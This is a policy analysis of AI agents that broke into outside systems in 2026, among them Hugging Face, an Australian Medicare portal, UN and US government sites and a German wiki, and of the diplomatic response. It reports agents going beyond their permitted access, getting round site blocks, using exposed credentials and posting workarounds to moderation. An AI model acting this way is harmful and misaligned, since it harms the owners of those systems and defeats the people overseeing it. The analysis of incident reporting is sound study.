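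Their real disagreement is over the remedy. Courts could make companies pay for careless testing without waiting for researchers to understand how models acquire goals. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, has likewise called liability the first line of defence. The panel replies that it can be hard to prove causation, define reasonable care or make one firm cover a very large loss. Here the loss was small, and causation was easy to establish, partly because OpenAI admitted what had happened. Companies have a reason to say less if they expect every admission to bring a lawsuit, so liability would work better alongside a duty to report incidents.

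Ahmed (2026) raises a different objection in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an article for the British outlet Byline Times. He alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties might influence what the panel emphasizes, but they cast less doubt on its account of the events, which it took from the two companies and METR and which outsiders can compare with the published reports.

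Even people who take the agents' behaviour seriously disagree about how alarmed to be. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way to an AI takeover, a figure based on her impression rather than any measurement. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* relays Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a term for an AI incident serious enough to cause alarm but small enough to leave time to act.

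### If OpenAI had not found out or had kept quiet

The attack became easy to attribute because OpenAI investigated an unrelated alert within a week and then published what it found. If the alert had failed, Hugging Face would still have had the name of an OpenAI server in its records, and Hugging Face or the police would probably have asked OpenAI about it.

Hugging Face could not have explained the attack from the server's name alone, since it could reasonably have concluded that somebody had broken into OpenAI too. Only OpenAI's records could show that the attacking agents were its own and that no person had ordered the attack. Both companies are American, so a court could have compelled OpenAI to hand over those records.

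A foreign victim would have been in a weaker position. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry's computers while looking for answers and OpenAI had stayed silent, Chinese investigators would have seen a skilled, persistent attack coming from an American AI company. OpenAI says the agents behaved in some ways like a coordinated group of human attackers. The ministry would have had good reason to suspect American espionage and no particular reason to believe Washington's truthful denial. The two governments could have ended up with conflicting accounts of an accident.

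OpenAI also had reasons to come forward that another company might lack. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, and it held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky. A company whose agents break into a system that nobody is monitoring faces far less pressure to disclose it.

An open-weight model would have made attribution harder still, and on 16 July Hugging Face could not rule out that the attacker had used one. OpenAI both made the models and ran the test, so it held all the records. If a small laboratory had run an open-weight model instead, only that laboratory could have kept such records, and it might have kept none. It might also have been in another country, or not have known what its agents had done, just as OpenAI did not know for a week. Hugging Face first thought an unknown attacker was responsible, and it might never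 have learned otherwise. OpenAI expects outside attackers to gain comparable capabilities.

### Answers to the five questions

1. **How soon outsiders knew the source, and when those concerned admitted it.** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.
2. **Where the harm landed.** It fell mainly on two American companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Users in many countries had to consider changing their login details, but no serious damage outside the United States is known.
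3. **Whom governments and the public blamed.** Critics blamed OpenAI for careless testing. The UN panel also blamed training methods that other companies use, and Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malice.
4. **What already existed.** The UN had a scientific panel, which worked from evidence that the companies and METR had published. No known treaty required a government to warn others about an AI incident.
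5. **What governments built, and how fast.** The panel published an analysis ten weeks after the attack. No treaty or new international body is known to have resulted from this incident alone.

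## AI agents in foreign and public systems: the Medicare portal and other small intrusions

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the company's agents entered an Australian government computer and opened non-public files while researching spending on medicines. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September. The damage was slight, but the victim was a foreign government, whereas the July attack mainly hit American companies.

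Other small cases came to light in the same months, affecting a UN trade body, American federal agencies, and companies whose systems AI models entered during tests. None was a large shock, but together they might put the same pressure on governments as one would.

### What the agent did in the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's universal health insurance scheme, Medicare, keeps a public website where researchers look up totals on the use of medical services. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI gave the model research questions that published statistics should answer, such as how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions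 in Victoria.

The government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to place the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time. Before turning to the Medicare site, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body.

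A site of this kind normally lets a visitor choose a few options and sends back a table. The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that the site had repeatedly blocked the agent and that it "found a way around those blocks".

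OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, and the portal held only totals. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier, more serious Australian breaches, including the 2022 attack on the health insurer Medibank, which compromised personal and claims data on about 9.7 million people.

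OpenAI's agents also behaved oddly on at least four other Australian government sites. A crime-statistics site in New South Wales returned configuration details and logs. Agents used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, and they tried and failed to get past the controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* adds that a model researching wildfires used specially written queries to infer details of a parks service's database. When the government announced the Medicare breach, Marles said the contact with the first three sites appeared entirely normal. OpenAI's fuller account, published five days later, made that description hard to defend for New South Wales and Victoria.

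### How the news reached Canberra

OpenAI did not notice the break-in when it happened. After the July attack, it began reviewing records of billions of earlier training and test runs, and its staff had logged the Medicare case by 12 August, 54 days after the event. The company then waited another 29 days, until 10 September Canberra time, before its security team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public.

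Agency staff found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials nine days after the email. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). His staff had worried that OpenAI would go public first.

A parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but that he now thought it better to give partial information early.

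The email is the best evidence for his second thoughts. After four weeks of checking, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to a system. But in its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials. Victims need to know this early so they can change their passwords at once. Australia lost that time and still didn't get an accurate report. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents avoids this problem by letting governments warn first and correct the details later.

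Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. Albanese has asked investigators why the government's own systems missed it.

### What Australia could demand from an American company

Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken far too long and had used an unacceptable channel. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports must be prompt, complete and sent to the right place. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency, and ordered a rapid review of companies' duties to report. It also arranged to move the data off the old portal.

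Australia's legal options were weaker. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian cybercrime law prohibits computer intrusions, and ministers asked the taskforce whether anyone had committed an offence. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that government sources thought OpenAI had probably not broken the law. Such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody had told the agent to break in. Even with a stronger case, Australian police would probably have needed American help to question the people who ran the model.

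The committee could question the company in public only because Kwon chose to fly to Sydney, since a national parliament has little power to make a witness who stays abroad testify.

Australia's best leverage over OpenAI may have been what the company wanted from it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that Australia would have to change its copyright law to attract data centres and local training of models. But Australia's security agencies also want these companies to train models there, because that would give the government "access and influence". Ministers who hope to host the companies' data centres therefore have a reason to be lenient with them.

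The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that OpenAI promised the government support for the affected agencies, money for cyber defences from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to recommend improvements. Ministers are considering whether to require reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing they would welcome such a requirement. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would already notify Australia of such an incident within days.

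The breach is not the only reason for the law that might contain such a duty. Charlton said the incident had confirmed the government's existing priorities. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* in Sydney, Albanese said that federal and state leaders would work together on national AI laws, which parliament would pass early the next year. He also mentioned data centres' use of water and power. By December, Information Age expected AI safety legislation in 2027. The breach probably strengthened the case for one part of a broader plan.

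### Statistics sites and a German wiki

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) publishes economic statistics online. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, an independent researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, found more than 16,000 requests to the site between 13 April and 19 June. He thought it "highly likely" that OpenAI operated the agents behind them, partly because some requests carried labels such as CHATGPTTEST1. When a simple request for public information failed, the agents guessed the names of data fields or sent the request through other websites.

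The 16,000 queries averaged about 235 a day, or one every six minutes, which is a light load for most websites, although they may have come in bursts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries* reports no confirmed theft of data or breach of UN systems. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing, so its contact with the UN seems to have followed the outsider's work. Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reports that UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting in response.

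On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had also used American government sites in unexpected ways. One agent retrieved public census data from a Commerce Department site using login details it had found online, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI agents accessed US government sites*. Others collected public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and shared it on an online forum. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) calls the access unauthorised and reports that both agencies say the agents exposed no private data. OpenAI says its agents did not use SEC login details or enter any SEC accounts.

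Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found that agents it suspected were OpenAI's had tried a crude attack on the Education Department's civil rights website and failed. It also recorded unwanted activity on sites belonging to the Justice Department and five American states, but could not firmly tie all of it to OpenAI. The source of even low-level activity like this can therefore remain in doubt until a company checks its own logs.

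OpenAI had not disclosed another small case abroad, in which agents used a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI, so researchers concluded that the company had probably found out and shut the agents down. Fortune (2026) reported this in September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's reply that it had considered the wiki case similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already published, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

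### Tests that reached real targets

The agents in those cases were mostly looking up information. Other intrusions began in cybersecurity tests, in which a developer tells a model to attack a fictional target.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The tests were badly configured, and the earliest dated from April. One model placed a harmful package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

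A Ukrainian report on the Medicare breach says Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach may have come a month earlier. Meta also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

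The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs and found no harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one Anthropic model in the institute's tests had used social engineering (manipulating people instead of software). According to OpenAI, the institute detected activity involving OpenAI's models on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. If one of those actions had damaged a computer abroad, the harm would have come from a government laboratory.

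The day after the institute's discovery, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about a separate mistake. The models in its tests were supposed to have no internet access but did. One fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so a model told to attack an invented organisation could reach a real one.

### The delays side by side

Some of the dates below mark a warning to the victim and others an announcement to the public, so the comparison is rough.

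| Case | When it happened | Who heard, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Canberra time | Services Australia, 10 September | 83 days |
| UNCTAD | 13 April to 19 June | UNCTAD, by 28 September | Up to 168 days from the first request and 101 from the last |
| SEC and Commerce Department | Summer; exact dates not public | The public, 25 September | Unknown |
| German wiki | June or earlier | The public, by 7 September | More than two months |
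| Anthropic's tests | April onwards | The public, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's test | May | The public, by late September | Up to almost five months |
| Meta's tests | Dates not public | The public, by September | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | Detected on 28 July | The public, by 10 August | Less than two weeks from detection |

OpenAI warned Hugging Face nine days after the July attack began, whereas the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident in under three days. Delays were shortest where someone was monitoring, as Hugging Face's security staff and the British testers were. Nobody was monitoring at Services Australia, and months passed before anyone outside OpenAI knew that something had happened.

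### Why a late company differs from a late state

When the Soviet government stayed silent about Chernobyl, Swedish scientists could still measure the fallout and work out roughly where it had come from. A state's silence usually delays an admission. But an AI agent that reads a few files may leave nothing that the victim notices, so a company's silence can hide the fact that anything happened.

The company may also not know about the incident. Soviet officials knew on the first day that a reactor had exploded, even if they misjudged its scale. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for about 54 of the 83 days. A duty to warn Australia at once would not have helped during that time unless OpenAI also had a duty to keep records of what its agents do and examine them promptly. The remaining delay, from 12 August, was OpenAI's choice.

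Since 1986, governments that have joined the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents have had to warn each other of accidents that could cause harm across borders. No known treaty required OpenAI to warn Australia about the break-in. Without an agreed procedure, OpenAI treated it as an ordinary software flaw and wrote to an email address where outsiders report security problems. A government would normally have contacted another government through its embassy or a designated office.

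Australia can require any AI company that does business there to report incidents, an advantage over Sweden in 1986, which could not regulate Soviet reactors. OpenAI's executives have good reason to comply with such a rule. This makes a treaty seem less urgent, but the rule would have little force against a foreign laboratory with no Australian customers. Companies might also prefer a single international procedure. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and a different deadline and form in every country would slow that work.

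### The five questions for the Medicare breach

1. **How soon outsiders knew the source, and when those concerned admitted it.** OpenAI told Services Australia 83 days after the breach, and the government told the public two weeks later.
2. **Where the harm landed.** It crossed from an American company to an Australian agency, but nobody is known to have lost personal data.
3. **Whom governments and the public blamed.** Australian ministers blamed OpenAI, above all for its delay. They also asked why their own defences had failed.
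4. **What already existed.** Australia had a cybercrime law, a signals intelligence agency and plans for AI legislation. It had no reporting rule designed for AI incidents.
5. **What governments built, and how fast.** Australia created a national taskforce within days of learning of the breach. No international body, treaty or standing procedure is known to have come from this case.

### Does repetition add up to a shock?

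On one view, these incidents give governments no reason to build international institutions. Australian ministers were angry with OpenAI but told the public that the impact was minor, and they could fix the weakness without foreign help. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese called the company constructive and open only days after complaining to Altman. A government that can get an apology, a witness and technical help from a company has little need for a treaty.

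The opposite view is that repeated small incidents can have the same effect as one large shock. Similar breaches at several companies suggest a problem that could start anywhere, while a single breach suggests one careless company. Herstatt's failure had more effect on central bankers because banks in other countries were failing too. The precedent is imperfect because those failures cost banks real money and central bank governors already met regularly. WannaCry and NotPetya did far more damage than any of the 2026 incidents, and neither led to a treaty.

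It is also hard to judge how often such incidents have recurred. The figure of more than 100 organisations comes from one company's review of its own agents, so it may count one large failure many times. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta are better evidence of a shared problem, because these companies built and tested their models separately. But several of the test intrusions happened because of an unintended internet connection, which companies can fix themselves. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had looked for unauthorised access by its models to Australian government systems and found none. The Medicare breach might therefore reflect how OpenAI trained its agents more than a tendency shared by all such systems.

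Companies also find more incidents when they search harder. OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of records. A rising count could therefore mean that agents are misbehaving more often, or only that more people are checking. A common duty to report would help governments tell the difference if it also required companies to search their records, since a company that never searched would have nothing to report.

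A reporting procedure is probably the most that incidents of this size can bring about between states. The procedure is a small burden, several of the parties already say they want one, and nobody has to accept blame before agreeing to it. International inspections or limits on training would burden companies and governments far more, and a minister seems unlikely to accept them after an incident in which an agent was looking for the price of skin cream.

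## Whether the 2026 incidents united governments or divided them

Several diplomatic efforts followed the AI incidents of summer 2026. Between 21 September and 23 November, the leaders of 20 countries called for work towards an international institution to oversee the most capable AI models, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, and France won support from governments and companies for a common declaration. None of these steps was legally binding. Neither the United States nor China joined the leaders' call or the French-led declaration at its launch, and President Trump rejected international control outright.

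Governments disagreed about what to do next, and the two leading powers had taken their positions well before the agents reached Hugging Face. Unlike with COVID-19, governments did not argue about where the intrusions had come from. OpenAI had admitted its part, and no government is known to have contradicted it.

### What governments signed

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal for control of frontier AI models, the most capable ones at any given time, in New York on 21 September, as leaders arrived for the UN General Assembly (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious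 incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain levels of capability.

The appeal initially had 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, though many reports counted 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. By the eve of a UN summit in late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The signatories took on no legal duty. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, they did not establish a new agency, specify the thresholds that would trigger action or set up a testing regime.

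The signatories referred to the incidents, writing that they had recently seen AI systems evade testing safeguards and gain "unauthorized access to real-world systems". But they named no company, victim or country, even though Anthony Albanese, who signed for Australia, told the public about the Medicare breach two days later. Leaving out the names probably made the appeal easier to sign. The World Health Assembly did the same in 2020, when it asked, without blaming any country, where COVID-19 had come from.

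On 23 September France convened the UN Security Council, whose 15 members heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face and from Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and for common standards for testing models. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face described the July attack and called for stronger standards for disclosing incidents. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that the members differed over how to respond. They are not known to have adopted a resolution.

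Two days later the White House and the Chinese government announced their dialogue and incident channel. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and it is not an agreement between states, since its parties are one government and six companies.

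On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed France's own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten companies and four civil-society organisations that signed with them. All of these governments except France had already signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. By late November, 17 states had endorsed the Paris text.

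The more important addition was the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose own government did not sign. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory, but that the French presidency gave no timetable and no penalties for breaking the promises. The quoted passages of the declaration describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and mention no particular incident.

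The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted the last event of the autumn, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, in Barbados on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses off the agenda. Guterres used the meeting to open discussion of a framework for managing AI risks, which would give countries a structure for building their own safety bodies. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation.

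| Date in 2026 | Step | Who joined | Legal force | Reference to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Finnish and Norwegian appeal | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission; 32 states by late November | None | Recent break-ins, without names |
| 23 September | Security Council briefing | The Council's 15 members | No known decision | Delangue described the July attack |
| 25 September | Dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | An understanding between leaders, not a treaty | Meant for future incidents; names no past one |
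| 9 November | Paris Call | Six governments and ten companies; 17 states by late November | None | None in the quoted passages |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | About 150 expected participants | No negotiated outcome planned | Guterres cited recent outages and cyberattacks |

### What each government thought the remedy was

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he also promised to encourage AI rather than rein it in, with the Department of Justice watching it closely. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international bodies should share good practice so that each country could build its own expertise. VOA reports that in November, at a summit of Pacific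 countries in Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he admitted it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

This argument is partly reasonable. A new international body would start with far less knowledge of frontier models than the companies have, and the American government can demand answers from most of the leading developers. But the argument fits the July attack better than the Medicare breach. In the July attack, one American company harmed another, and American law could deal with it. After the Medicare breach, Australian ministers had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill, and more expertise in Canberra would not give them the right to see records in San Francisco.

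The Chinese government spoke more warmly of international cooperation. Its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should keep improving their regulations, prepare for emergencies and work together across borders, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted them to "attach equal importance to development and security". When Xi Jinping met Trump the next day, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. Neither Fu nor Xi criticised OpenAI in these remarks, although Delangue had just told the Council that his company turned to a Chinese model for its defence because American ones were more restricted.

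China supported cooperation but did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. It also formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face first disclosed the attack. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American wish for talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the lead in AI, and expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. If Chinese officials share that suspicion, they have a reason to see proposals for international limits as an attempt to hold China back.

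The governments behind the September appeal saw the loss of human control as the danger and wanted a standing institution to address it. Stubb told Politico he would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He was willing to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it came under the UN. Støre thought the G7 and G20, being smaller, could discuss the subject with more focus. Both seem to have wanted a route that the United States would not immediately block.

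Europe was divided. Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not sign at the launch, although France later wrote its own text. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the Paris meeting remotely and offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, backed more exchange on how to assess risks but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. A government with that view could still share test results but would be slow to accept common rules.

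Guterres supported the appeal. He had called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to the General Assembly, and Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes him welcoming an institution that could set standards and enable verification. His proposals in Barbados were milder. *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates' state news agency, WAM, describes an international framework with independent oversight but no single model for all countries. The framework would let countries compare assessments, use common terms and learn from one another's incidents.

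Poorer countries also complain that they could suffer from AI incidents without having the means to respond or a fair share of the benefits. Gill pointed out that companies build the models in a few places, while the risks can spread anywhere. Citing the World Development Report, he said that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had six. The Bridgetown organisers held a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, and Guterres proposed a global fund to build countries' capacity. The UN-backed network for this work already has 27 centres.

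This complaint applies to sharing incident reports, because a warning helps only a government that can act on it. Even Australia's systems missed the Medicare intrusion. A country with no response team could be unable to check its servers even after a prompt and accurate warning. The September signatories, who included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, partly accepted this point by asking that every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

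Campaigners attacked the diplomacy for a different reason. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, said that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports him arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while European and American authorities could already enforce their laws on computer attacks and hold developers liable. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls in its *Statement* for every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and shut out of its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. Both remedies rely on national law and need no agreement between governments, but a small country that shut out a large developer could lose more than the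 developer did.

In 2026 governments broadly accepted the same facts but proposed incompatible remedies. No government is known to have claimed that the Hugging Face attack was espionage or that OpenAI's account was false. After Chernobyl, by contrast, Western governments and Gorbachev told opposing stories, but both stories supported prompt reporting of accidents. In 2026 governments came closest to agreement on reporting serious incidents. The September signatories, the companies at the Security Council and Guterres all asked for some form of reporting, and the United States and China agreed to a version between themselves.

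### One dialogue under two names

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text of what Trump and Xi agreed. The seventh item establishes the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and one sentence of that item covers the incident channel. The White House called the same talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

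The Chinese account does not support that claim. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes Trump's remark that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi liked the name, and it kept writing "artificial intelligence".

The difference is mostly in wording, since American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But it could matter when someone must decide whether to raise an event through the channel. A fraud ring's use of a small, cheap model is an AI incident, but an official might reasonably doubt that it is a "super intelligence" incident. The two governments have not published a definition that would settle this.

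It is also unclear whether the next round of the dialogue, due in November, took place. Neither government is known to have announced by early December that it had. On 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were establishing the channel. He expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

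Trump and Xi did meet again in China that month. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. A spoken understanding may still influence the two armed forces, but other governments cannot know its exact terms, and neither side could easily show that the other had broken it.

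### What the incident channel lacks

Bessent described the channel as a direct line on which either side could promptly warn the other about a serious incident. A quick call might stop one government from mistaking an accidental intrusion for the other's espionage. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents serves a similar purpose, and comparing the channel with it shows how much the two governments still have to decide.

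| | Convention on nuclear accidents, 1986 | US–China channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give the warning | The government responsible for the accident | Neither government has a published duty |
| Who receives it | Affected states and the IAEA | The other government only |
| What triggers it | A release that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety | Not defined |
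| What it contains | Time, place, expected spread and assumed cause | Not defined |
| How the government learns of the event | From plants that it runs or licenses | No reporting duty for companies announced |

The last row matters most, because a government can pass on only what it knows. The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of the effect. Even if the United States and Australia had had such a channel in June, American officials could not have used it to warn Canberra until they heard of the breach. OpenAI logged the case on day 54. If the law had required it to tell its own government within three days of finding a break-in, the warning could have reached Canberra on day 57 instead of day 83. A reporting duty alone would not have shortened the first 54 days.

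Company commitments fill only part of this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic promised early warnings in the Paris Call, but the promise is voluntary, and neither the United States nor China signed the text at its launch. Google and Meta, whose models had also reached real targets during tests, did not sign it either. None of the ten companies that signed is Chinese, so American officials would depend entirely on what a Chinese developer chose to tell the Chinese government about an incident.

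The threshold for using the channel is another problem. Before the summit, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for incidents that "rise to a national security level". After the leaders had agreed, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify. If the two governments keep that threshold, few incidents like those known from 2026 would lead to a call. The Hugging Face attack hit mainly American companies, and the Medicare portal held only totals. Officials would probably use the channel for a large event but not for the smaller ones that might have warned them about it.

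A channel between two governments also leaves out all the others. The victims abroad in 2026 included an Australian agency and a UN trade body. The United States could warn Australia, a close ally, through other means, but Kenya or Moldova might have to wait for the company to contact them.

Beijing could doubt even a prompt call. To confirm that nobody had ordered an intrusion, it would need access to the American company's logs or a report from experts it trusted, and the announced terms provide for neither. The channel would not help with deliberate attacks, since no government is likely to report its own.

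These are gaps in a short announcement, and negotiators could fill most of them later. A standing line with a named office at each end would require very little. It would be more useful if both governments first required their own companies to report to them, which neither needs the other's consent to do.

### Did the incidents cause these steps?

Several of the steps would probably have happened without any intrusion. According to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), the Chinese government confirmed plans in May for a formal AI dialogue, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, when both countries were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Reuters reported the planned talks on 21 July, the same day OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the attack, so the admission can hardly have led officials to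 start preparing them.

The Security Council had also met on AI before the incidents, first in 2023 and again in 2024 and September 2025. The UN's scientific panel predated them too. Britain, South Korea and France had hosted international AI summits before India held one in February 2026, where 88 countries and organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). That declaration was mostly about access to AI, skills and growth. It attracted many more endorsements than the September appeal had by late November, perhaps because it did not raise the prospect of a body that might one day verify what countries were doing.

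The two leading powers barely changed their positions. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed centralised control of AI. He gave the Council much the same message a year later. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the 2025 meeting that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Fu Cong's 2026 speech was consistent with that position. If the incidents had worked as a shock is supposed to, at least one of these governments should have changed its view of international rules.

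The case that the incidents had some effect is strongest for the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, whose sentence about break-ins would have made little sense before the summer. DCNews, relaying Politico, reports that the organisers used the Hugging Face attack to argue for urgency, and cash.ch names reports of such capabilities as the trigger. Støre gave a different reason, telling the Norwegian outlet VG that the initiative responded to AI companies' concerns about increasingly capable systems, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) notes that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both called for a slower pace before they went to the Council.

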